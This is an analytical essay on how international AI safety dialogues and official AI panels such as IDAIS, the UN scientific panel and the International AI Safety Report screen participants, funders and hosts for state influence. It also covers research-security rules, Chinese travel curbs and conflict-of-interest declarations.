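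Canada screens applications for federal research grants against a published list. Under its policy on sensitive technology research, which took effect in May 2024, a project that aims to advance a sensitive technology, such as AI, cannot receive a grant if anyone working on it is affiliated with a "named research organization" or receives funding or in-kind support from one. The list names institutions that the government connects with foreign military or security services. Most are in China, and some are in Russia and Iran.

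The Canadian policy affects an organiser who wants to pay for a workshop out of a Canadian research grant, or a Canadian guest whose flight a listed university has offered to cover. It doesn't stop a Canadian from attending a meeting with someone from a listed university. Whether a meeting on AI safety aims to "advance" AI is open to argument, so the applicant should ask the granting agency beforehand. The simplest precaution is for the forum to pay for Canadians' travel from its own funds.

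European rules are softer. In May 2024, the Council of the European Union adopted a recommendation on research security, calling on member states to help universities and funders assess the risks of international work, including unwanted transfers of knowledge and foreign interference. The recommendation does not single out any country or bind organisers directly. A European host university may still want to know who the foreign partners are, what the subject is and who is paying, and it may not finish its checks in time if an organiser requests a room at short notice.

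In Britain the main document is *Trusted Research*, in which the government's security agencies advise academics to find out who their partners are, protect unpublished work and follow export law. It includes guidance on travelling to conferences abroad. Universities can also consult the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team about a particular partner. The team's advice is also not binding, but a university will seldom ignore a warning.

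Screening by list is quick, but it treats a physicist in a listed university's weapons laboratory the same as an ethicist on the same campus. Guidance allows for the difference between them, but it leaves the decision to an administrator who, like the managers at Ames, has more to fear from saying yes than from saying no.

### Permission to leave China

For years China has restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice to March 2025 and lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reported reasons.

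The advice has since become a requirement for some. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before any trip abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carried the report, officials choose whom to restrict by how critical they judge each person to be, rather than by rank or employer, so an organiser can't tell from a job title who needs approval.

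By September, Chinese officials had begun telling certain AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities bar people from leaving the country if they consider them a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

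The exit-ban rules are public, but the evidence for the approval requirement comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are affected. Academics can apparently still take part in dialogues abroad, since Tsinghua scientists signed the IDAIS statement from London in 2026. The new rules are more likely to keep away participants from Chinese companies, who know most about how the newest models work.

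A guest who needs official approval to travel is on the second step of the scale of state influence. The requirement affects who attends, because the convener meets only the people officials were willing to let go, but it doesn't show that anyone has told the guest what to say. The family rule gives officials more influence, since a guest may worry that an indiscreet remark will affect his children's travel as well as his own.

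Chinese guests don't need permission to travel abroad if a meeting is held in China, but the Chinese government then controls the visas and the venue. If the meeting is in a third country, both sides need someone's permission to attend. IDAIS has alternated between China and third countries, which spreads the inconvenience. A video call avoids border controls, but export controls still apply to what people say, and an employer that won't let a researcher travel may not let them join a call either.

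In any of these places, the convener should ask guests at the start which permissions they need and how long these usually take. It should also set a minimum number of participants from each side in advance, so that it can postpone the meeting without an argument in the last week. If a guest drops out a few days beforehand and their ministry or company offers a replacement, the convener will be tempted to accept to keep the delegations balanced, even though it did not choose this person and has no time to check them. Conveners can avoid this by keeping their own list of reserves and leaving the seat empty if none of them can come.

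## Unofficial AI safety dialogues: who is invited, who pays and what is published

A convener who keeps a list of reserves still needs a rule for deciding who goes on it. The guide by Guest and colleagues, published on 31 October 2023, is probably the fullest public advice for AI safety dialogues. Fynn Heide, who later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, worked on both the guide and the first IDAIS meeting, which took place around the same day at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The guide is therefore good evidence of what one convener thought at the start, but it isn't an independent standard for judging him.

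### What the guide recommends, and what it leaves out

Guest, Aird and Heide based their guide on accounts of past meetings, handbooks on Track II diplomacy and their own experience, which they admit was limited with dialogues. The past meetings were Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a series of workshops on AI ethics for participants from Eastern and Western countries. The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. The three advise organisers to ignore a recommendation if its reasoning does not fit their case.

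The guide recommends "non-partisan" funders, by which it mainly means foundations that people don't strongly associate with a political party or with a hawkish or dovish attitude to another participating country. It gives Cyrus Eaton as a cautionary example.

This is a test of a funder's reputation. Eaton fails it, although no government was paying him, while the CIA's Farfield Foundation might well have passed. The test protects a dialogue's credibility, but it would detect hidden state money only by luck. The guide doesn't cover how a funder became rich, whether the money really comes from someone else, or what share of the budget it covers. It refers readers to one of the Track II handbooks for more on funding.

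The guide allows participants with government ties and recommends that each side include people with different views of the other country, so that a delegation is not all hawks or all doves. An organiser can check candidates' views by reading what they have written, but this works poorly for people who can't safely publish a dissenting view.

Guests should also be honest, good with people, realistic about the problem and keen to solve it. They should have good connections to the groups that the dialogue hopes to influence and be ready to look beyond official positions, but these two qualities may conflict. Someone whose career depends on a ministry may have excellent connections but little freedom to depart from its position. The guide doesn't say which quality matters more.

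The guide recommends vetting only to find people who will obey its rule against sharing technical specifics. It does not mention a signed declaration of employment and funding. It also does not say who should do the vetting, or what an organiser should do on discovering halfway through a meeting that a guest has to report to a ministry. It says facilitators should be open about their own motives, because trust suffers if these come out later, but it does not extend this reasoning to funders and hosts, to whom it also applies.

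These omissions are understandable, because there were few such dialogues in 2023 and the guide was mainly about making them effective. The guide focused more on the risk that outsiders would see participants as consorting with an adversary than on the risk that a government would infiltrate the meeting.

### Who hosts IDAIS and who signs

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes lists of signatories, so readers can count who signed at the first four meetings.

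| Meeting | Host or partner | Signatories | From institutions in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | FAR.AI and two partners | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No partner named | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 31 | 11 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 15 |

About half the signatories came from Chinese institutions when IDAIS met in China, compared with 21% at Ditchley Park and 35% in Venice. Travel is the obvious explanation, though local partners may also have suggested names. The Chinese share over all four meetings was about two-fifths, but a critic could make IDAIS look tilted either way by picking a single meeting.

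IDAIS describes its guests as leading scientists and governance experts, but its accounts of the meetings give no criteria for choosing them. The lists suggest that it relies heavily on people it already knows. Of the 32 who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement, and six people signed all four statements. According to the guide, this helps because returning guests know the rules and trust one another. But as with Pugwash's reliance on personal recommendation, outsiders cannot tell whether the organisers turned anyone down, or why.

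Hosts are often participants too. Andrew Yao, one of the four founders, is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, signed the Venice statement. Robert Trager signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which he directs, co-hosted the London meeting in April 2026. Small forums naturally turn to people they know for venues, but one person may then suggest guests, provide the venue and sign the result, so screeners have to check hosts and participants together.

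The Safe AI Forum's own employees also sign. Four signed in Venice and three in Shanghai. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, signed too. He has joined the forum's board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). These signatures aren't improper, but they shouldn't be counted when measuring how many outside experts agreed with the text.

Some signatories, though called "scientists", have close ties to governments. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, heads Singapore's AI safety institute. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry, signed in Shanghai.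 Because serving officials signed in Venice, that meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II, even if the officials were speaking for themselves. Inviting such people is consistent with the guide's advice to choose guests who can reach decision-makers.

IDAIS has updated the affiliations in its lists. It describes Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate under the Beijing meeting of March 2024, seven months before he won the prize. That is harmless, but other job titles on the page may not be the ones people held when they signed, which are the ones that matter for screening.

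Three leading figures from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed in Beijing and two signed in Venice, but nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai, four months after it went on the US Entity List. The listing doesn't forbid such meetings, and the lists of signatories don't show why the academy was missing. The organisers may have become nervous, the academy may have lost interest, or Shanghai institutions may simply have taken the places because the meeting was in their city. The academy's prominence among the Beijing signatories also makes it worth asking who helped to host that meeting.

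### When officials see the text, and what the translations show

In Beijing and Shanghai, as in Venice, the scientists held their own discussions before presenting a statement to officials or policymakers. This order makes it harder for an official to dictate the wording, but no rule about timing could stop a drafter from leaving out something he expects the next day's audience to dislike.

IDAIS says that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. It doesn't name them or their ministries, so readers can't judge how much their enthusiasm mattered. In Venice, by contrast, it named the most prominent policy figure, former Irish president Mary Robinson, who signed the statement.

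The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the whole statement in English, along with a Chinese translation labelled as official. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

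This looks like careless translation rather than the result of anyone's instructions, since it is hard to see why a government would want less money and more deaths in the sentence. A difference in how the two versions define "non-state actors", whose attacks are the subject of the statement, may matter more. The English footnote includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without authorisation from a government. A criminal gang that a government has hired to break into a foreign power grid fits the English definition but apparently not the Chinese one.

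There is no evidence that anyone made this change on purpose. But a directed participant who couldn't alter the English text might still influence the translation, which few of the foreign signatories can read. Before publication, a convener should ask someone who reads both languages and took no part in the drafting to compare the two versions. The guide recommends glossaries of technical terms and translators who know the subject, but it treats language as a barrier to understanding rather than something to check. Because both texts are public, outsiders can at least compare them for themselves.

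The subject of the statement also suited Washington and Beijing, which can each condemn terrorists and lone hackers without discussing their own cyber operations. The scientists may have sensibly chosen a subject on which agreement was possible, or they may have thought the danger from non-state actors more urgent, which is the reason they give. A published agenda would show whether they considered attacks by states and decided to leave them out.

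### Who pays for IDAIS

Three funders have published grants to the Safe AI Forum or to IDAIS:

- Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the forum for its work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* gives no date for them.
- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, gave $500,000 in 2024 for the general support of IDAIS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, a page that lists grants made with his money, confirms the sum.
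- The Packard Foundation, set up by a founder of Hewlett-Packard and his wife, gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months, according to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

These grants total $2,117,513, of which Open Philanthropy gave 55%, Tallinn 24% and Packard 21%. The percentages combine several years and cover only the grants that the funders have disclosed, so they are not shares of the Safe AI Forum's budget. Open Philanthropy's grants were for the forum's policy work in general. The forum does research, advises other non-profits and runs workshops besides IDAIS, so some of that money may not have paid for dialogues.

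A funder's share of the forum's revenue is what it gave in a year divided by the forum's total revenue for that year. American charities report their revenue on a public tax form, the Form 990. The forum's revenue for the early years is hard for outsiders to work out, because FAR.AI handled the forum's money as a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that administers funds for a project without charitable status of its own). FAR.AI posts its Forms 990 for 2022 to 2024 on its transparency page, but the revenue on them covers everything FAR.AI did. Dividing Tallinn's $500,000 by that total would understate his share of IDAIS's funding.

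The grant pages alone don't show what share of the forum's income any funder provided. The forum left FAR.AI in 2024, so that year's money may be split between two organisations' accounts. From 2025, the forum's own return should cover the whole year, and Packard's $300,000 could be compared with the forum's total revenue. Even then, a charity may record a grant in the year it was promised rather than the year it was paid. Open Philanthropy's two grants can't be assigned to any year without a date. The forum could resolve this by publishing the percentage of its income that its largest funder provided each year.

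None of this points to hidden state backing. The three funders published the grants themselves, and the fortunes behind them come from well-known technology companies. Open Philanthropy's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. However, the committee that approved Tallinn's grant includes between two and five anonymous voters, and it approaches organisations itself instead of taking applications. The money is plainly Tallinn's, but the convener can't look up everyone who decided where it went. The convener could reasonably ask the committee to confirm in writing that no voter acts for a government.

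In 2024 Tallinn also gave $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He has also funded prototypes of hardware for governing how people use AI chips. A Chinese critic could say that one of IDAIS's funders is also paying for work that might help the United States keep chips from China.

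Calling a funder a hawk over one grant would be a stretch, since the research may not have favoured tighter controls. But the guide's non-partisan test covers this sort of association. The convener should find such grants before a hostile newspaper does, and be able to tell Chinese guests what the funder knows about the dialogue and what say it has in it.

The funders also support some of the people and institutions that take part in the dialogues. In 2024, Tallinn gave $4 million to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and $1 million in general support to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, signed in Shanghai the following year. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $5,423,018 for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, apparently the body that co-hosted the London meeting. If so, Open Philanthropy supported both hosts of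 that meeting, though an outsider reading the invitation might have thought they were independent of each other.

This isn't state influence, and Bengio and Hendrycks were warning about AI long before these grants. But it does make the dialogue more vulnerable to the charge that a few rich donors who worry about AI catastrophes have paid for a statement of their own views. The participants in Venice applied similar reasoning to research on verifying AI safety claims. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* says this research should have a wide range of government and philanthropic funders, to ensure its independence and credibility. IDAIS's known grants don't meet that standard, because they all came from private donors in the West.

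Money from China would widen the range of funders but might bring state influence. IDAIS may already receive some Chinese support in kind, because a partner that provides rooms, meals or translators is also a funder. In its account of the Shanghai meeting, IDAIS names the partners but does not state what they paid for.

Press coverage needs the same check. A Noema article likened IDAIS to Pugwash, but the Berggruen Institute publishes Noema and co-hosted the Venice meeting that prompted the article. The article also places the first IDAIS meeting at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley Park. The British government held its AI summit at Bletchley the same week, so the error makes an unofficial meeting sound like part of an official one.

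### Singapore and Brookings

Forums differ in what they publish. Singapore's government hosted a scientific exchange on AI safety in April 2025, as part of the Singapore Conference on AI. The participant list on a government website has 111 entries, with names and employers (SCAI, 2025). It includes OpenAI's head of safety systems, a research leader from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an official from France's national institute for evaluating AI.

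A list of attendees is more informative than a list of signatories, because it includes people who came but didn't endorse anything. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai, but he isn't on its list of signatories for that meeting. He may have disagreed, needed permission to sign, or left early. IDAIS doesn't say how many others attended without signing.

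| Forum | Criteria for invitations | Names | Funders | Host's state ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, 1957–60 | Eminence and balance between the blocs, mostly by recommendation | Official lists of participants, with some staff left out | Eaton well known; some small donors not clearly identifiable | None in Nova Scotia; Soviet hosts in Moscow |
| IDAIS, 2023–26 | Not published in its accounts of the meetings | Signatories; full attendance not published | Grants published by three funders; partners' contributions not published | Private institute in Venice; government-backed laboratory among the partners in Shanghai |
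| Singapore, 2025 | Not published with the list | Participants and employers | Not published with the list | The host is the government |

Singapore's ties are the strongest in the table, but also the easiest to allow for, because a government website is clearly not an independent committee. However, scientists whose employers would object to their names appearing there would probably stay away, and they can't be identified from the list.

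Brookings, the Washington think tank, holds a series called the Forum for Cooperation on AI under the Chatham House Rule. It published the background briefing for the 23 July meeting in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), so outsiders could see what participants had been asked to read while the speakers stayed anonymous. A biased convener can strongly influence a discussion by choosing the facts in the briefing, and neither a list of participants nor a final statement would reveal this. IDAIS could also publish its briefings at almost no cost and without exposing any participant.

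Some people also take part in more than one forum. Casper and Mindermann name Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and Ong Chen Hui and Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice. Conveners of other dialogues attend IDAIS as guests, including Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Fu Ying led the Chinese side of a separate dialogue on AI between Tsinghua and Brookings.

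Few people know both the subject and the other country, so some overlap between forums' guest lists is hard to avoid. The overlap can help with screening, because a convener can ask colleagues how a guest behaved at other forums. But when two forums reach the same conclusion, a reader can't tell whether two independent groups agreed without comparing the lists.

### Private, but not secret

Pugwash called its meetings private but not secret. The public could know that a conference was taking place, where it was and who attended, but not who said what.

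Governments could learn much more than the public because Eaton's office posted them the proceedings and some governments debriefed their own scientists. This suited an organisation that wanted to influence governments, but the policy therefore protected delegates mainly from journalists, legislators and suspicious colleagues, and hardly at all from their own states.

Guest and colleagues suggest that a forum might hide attendees' names from the public, but they think hiding them from governments is neither possible nor desirable. They argue that secrecy can still help, because a public outcry can make a government less willing to deal with a scientist, even if it already knew that the scientist had attended. This reason is sensible, but the secrecy leaves an outsider trying to assess state influence with less information than any of the states involved.

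The Chatham House Rule protects the identity of everyone present, not only the speaker. Read strictly, it covers attendance as well as remarks, so a forum should get its guests' consent before publishing their names. The Rule protects a scientist who voices doubts about his government's policy. It also protects ideas, since a proposal for inspecting data centres may get a fairer hearing in Washington if nobody there knows that a Chinese scientist suggested it.

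The same anonymity can protect a directed participant. Outsiders can't learn that the call to soften a paragraph came from one delegation, or that three guests from the same ministry made identical speeches. The guide says that confidentiality may reduce accountability in harmful ways but is worthwhile for this kind of dialogue. A convener can restore some accountability without breaking the Rule by reporting which topics the group discussed and then dropped, and whether the objections came from one country or several. However, naming the country comes close to identifying the speaker when its delegation has only two or three members.

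As a compromise, the guide proposes publishing a list of participants that is marked as incomplete. Withholding some names protects people such as a company researcher whose employer dislikes the meeting, or an American who fears a congressional inquiry. The published names give the meeting some credibility, which matters if the organizers want people to read its statement.

The guests missing from a published list are likely to be the ones a screener would most want to see, since people ask to be left off because of whom they work for or what their government might do. A forum could reduce this problem by publishing totals for the unnamed guests, such as the number from each country, from governments and from companies. For a small meeting, it could combine categories so that readers couldn't identify anyone. It could also let a respected outsider see the full list in confidence and report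 whether the published part is representative.

Asilomar went further and admitted journalists. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, thought this had kept people from seeing it as a secretive group of scientists imposing its conclusions on everyone else. The guide recommends this approach if a forum badly needs public legitimacy, but otherwise prefers confidentiality. The make-up of the meeting supports that caution. By the guide's count, 86 participants came from American institutions and 53 from elsewhere, including only five from the Soviet Union and one from Poland. Nearly everyone could therefore speak in front of a reporter without worrying about the government at home, which would not be true at a meeting in Beijing or, for some guests, in Washington.

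A forum can give outsiders much of what they need to judge it without naming vulnerable guests. It can publish each funder's name, contribution and share of the budget, and state what every host paid for. It can report how many people attended as well as how many signed, because 32 signatures from 33 attendees are stronger evidence of consensus than 32 from 60. It can record participants' affiliations at the time of the meeting, and name the ministries of any officials it met. A Chinese partner or a nervous company may refuse some of this, in which case the forum can say which item is missing and publish the rest.

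## Official AI panels and summits: nomination, conflicts of interest and exclusion

Official bodies screen their members mostly through rules written in advance, such as those on who may nominate, how many members may share a country or an employer, and what each member must declare. The organizers of an unofficial forum can decline to invite someone they distrust, but an official body rarely has that freedom because governments set it up and expect a say in who sits on it.

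### How the UN chose forty experts

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) sets the rules for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and may not prescribe policy. Their mandate excludes military AI, a subject on which governments are especially likely to instruct their scientists.

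Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to offer the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominations. Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Under the resulting compromise, the Secretary-General held an open call and recommended forty names, giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states, and the General Assembly made the appointments.

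Candidates for the unpaid position had to fill in an online form and send a CV of up to three pages (United Nations, *Open Call for Candidates*). More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*).

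The short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* do not show which of the forty members a government nominated. This would be useful to know, although a government may nominate someone simply on merit. Some governments treat members as their own in any case. At a briefing in June 2026, Brazil's delegate said that the Brazilian member embodied an approach Brazil had "consistently advocated for", and Poland's said his country was proud to have a citizen on the panel.

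### What the cap on nationality counts

No more than two members of the panel may share a nationality or an affiliation. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and another 34 countries have one each. If both members from one country took orders from their government, they would make up only 5% of the panel.

The cap is based on citizenship, however, and the panel looks quite different when its members are grouped in other ways. Ten of the forty are citizens of EU countries, which often take a common position at the UN. Eight members hold posts at American universities, though only two of these are listed as American. Three more work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. A scientist who works abroad may depend on the host country for a visa and a salary while his relatives live in his home country, so both governments could put pressure on him.

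The limit on affiliations has a similar weakness, because it applies to each organization separately and so does not limit an industry's total share. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most allowed. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, and the biographies suggest that there is one each from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

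The only employer the resolution excludes outright is the UN itself. Government officials and company employees are eligible.

### Objections to the list

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, although the United States forced a vote on another text at the same meeting. The EU said at the time that it had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

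When the forty names came up for approval in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said her country would not cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and criticised the selection as "nontransparent", the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Her complaint about transparency has some merit, since the UN published its criteria but not how the three reviewing bodies had applied them. Her concern about authoritarian influence was too general to test because she named no member or act.

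Ukraine had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated, and cited his links with Russian institutions, including what it called his role in managing a leading state-owned bank. His biography lists a narrower role, managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, but also says that he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Anyone could have found these ties without seeing a declaration of interests.

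Several other members are close to their governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency. Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, which a Chinese provincial government helped found. Ukraine was at war with Russia and had its own reasons to single out the Russian member, but its question about conflicting interests was reasonable and would apply to all of these members.

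The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could register its objection to one person only by abstaining on all forty. Separate votes on each name would have let states reject a doubtful candidate, but also trade votes and block scientists whose findings they disliked. It would be better for an independent reviewer to examine objections before the list reaches the Assembly.

### Who reads the declarations

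Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest as part of their nominations, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution gives financial, professional and personal interests as examples.

Negotiators made this disclosure duty stricter but may have narrowed its scope. One United Nations (2025) draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft made disclosure compulsory and dropped the three adjectives. The final text still covers interests that "may affect" a member's independence, which arguably includes potential conflicts. It is less clear whether the text covers perceived conflicts, which matter because the panel's influence depends on governments trusting it.

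The resolution names no one to review the declarations, does not require their publication and sets no penalty for a false one. The three UN bodies presumably saw the first declarations, which were part of the nominations. Since the appointments, the panel has had to manage its own conflicts of interest. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write and administer the rules of procedure. By contrast, a plenary of all member states decides such rules for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels.

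The EU asked about this at the June briefing, noting that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, answered that the panel had continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. She said members raise any concern about undue influence among themselves, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The safeguards she listed did not include an outside reviewer or a penalty.

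Colleagues who meet two or three times a week may notice odd behaviour that a form would not reveal. But they have to work together for three years, and Ressa told the Assembly that they had begun as strangers and were "coming out as friends". Friendship makes it harder to accuse a colleague of taking instructions, especially if the rules contain no procedure for doing so.

A week after the panel's first report came out in July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it for failing to demonstrate the panel's independence. They wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as the panel's donors, but did not give amounts or conditions.

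Spain's role shows why it would help to publish the amounts donors give. Spain co-facilitated the resolution, offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting and gave money, and a Spanish scientist sits on the panel. The members then held their April retreat in Madrid. All of this is public and none of it is improper, but a reader can't tell whether Spain paid for most of the panel's work or a small part of it. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public but doesn't specify whether that includes the amounts.

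Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had found no evidence of capture. They also disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published their criticism disclosed its Omidyar funding. These disclosures took a few sentences and gave readers most of what they needed to judge the criticism.

Other expert bodies handle declarations in different ways. The table draws on Tucker and colleagues, and on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* for the EU's panel on AI.

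| Body | What happens to a declaration |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Goes into a searchable public database |
| World Health Organization | Members disclose interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Stays confidential; a standing committee reviews it |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Public; the EU's AI Office manages conflicts |
| UN panel on AI | Goes in with the nomination, with updates afterwards; no reviewer named in the resolution |

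Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations of interest and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. Publication would let outsiders check the declarations, but it could harm members whose governments are hostile to them. Ressa told the Assembly that her government had once tried to jail her. A prosecutor in such a country could use a list of foreign grants against a member. The panel could publish members' employers, paid posts and large grants, and have an outside committee review more personal matters in confidence.

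The biographies of Haitao Song, one of the two Chinese members, and Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico don't even say where the men work. Both employers are easy to look up, so the omissions are probably careless, but a body that relies on disclosure should at least list its members' employers.

### What a declaration misses

Declarations work best against commercial conflicts because money from a company usually leaves a record. Some critics think disclosure is too weak even for these conflicts. The EU barred anyone employed by or under contract to an AI provider from its scientific panel, a rule that would exclude the UN panel's four technology employees. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that even the EU would find it impossible to manage the remaining conflicts, because AI companies have spent years funding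 think tanks and academics. If so, excluding company employees mainly removes the most visible conflicts.

State influence is harder to declare. A declaration form, like a curriculum vitae, will usually reveal a state salary but not instructions from a ministry. A member who receives such instructions could complete the UN's declaration truthfully without mentioning them, because they aren't obviously a financial, professional or personal interest.

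A form meant to detect state influence would ask about it directly:

- Has any government asked you to report on the panel's discussions, show it a draft or take a position?
- Do you need anyone's permission to attend, or to sign the report?
- Did a government nominate you, and has it asked for anything since?
- Would you lose a post, a grant or the right to travel if the report displeased your government?

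Some members would lie, and others would be in danger if they answered honestly. As with a donor's signed statement, a lie would at least give the panel grounds to act later, but only if its rules allowed it to remove a member. Members of the EU panel may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. That rule doesn't help the panel detect an instruction either, but it makes following one a clear breach.

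### What a directed member could do

Since screening can't reliably find a directed participant, an official panel also needs rules that limit the damage one could do. The UN panel has some good ones. Bengio told the Assembly that, once the report was written, each member could sign off on it or have a disagreement recorded at the end. Nobody recorded a disagreement, and no single member could have vetoed the majority view.

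A directed member could have more effect earlier, in the drafting. The panel split into seven working groups, which averaged about six people if each member joined one. Urgent decisions were made by an editorial group that included at least one volunteer from each working group. One determined person has much more influence in a group of six than in a panel of forty, and a member acting on instructions has a strong reason to volunteer for the editorial group. The panel partly guarded against this by letting every member read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, but few members probably had much time to do so, because the report came out less than five months after they were appointed.

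Seeking consensus also gives cautious or obstructive members some power over the wording. Ressa said the most contested findings needed the most negotiation, and she called the agreed text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A member who wanted to protect his government could keep asking for more evidence on one subject until the others softened the passage. Honest scientists also ask for more evidence, so his colleagues would have trouble recognizing his motive.

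The published text doesn't help outsiders tell either. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) claims "broad consensus" and notes that members need not endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complained that this wording played down disagreements that the panel's mandate required it to document. Bengio had already answered part of their criticism when he described the sign-off at a briefing, but his account would have been more useful to readers in the report itself. At the February vote, Britain had already urged the panel to publish its procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

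The secretariat's staff need checking too. According to Oweke, governments preferred to rely on a wider group of agencies rather than have the UN's digital technology office run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The UN says that this office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies, and that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. The UN does not review or approve the findings. But the office also reviewed the candidates and has its own policy aims, so Tucker and colleagues recommend clearly separating it from the panel's scientific work.

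### The International AI Safety Report

The states at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, commissioned the International AI Safety Report series, which Bengio chairs. For the 2026 edition, the UN, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and 29 countries, including China, each nominated one adviser (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The advisers provided "technical feedback only", according to the report's list of contributors. Bengio and the independent experts he led had full discretion over the content.

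Governments therefore chose some of the people who commented on the text but not the people who wrote it. An adviser acting on instructions could submit comments that suited his ministry, and the writers could ignore them. This arrangement is probably better if the main worry is government control over the wording. It also keeps experts involved whom a stricter screen might reject, such as serving officials, whose advice can be useful even if they are not free to write what they like.

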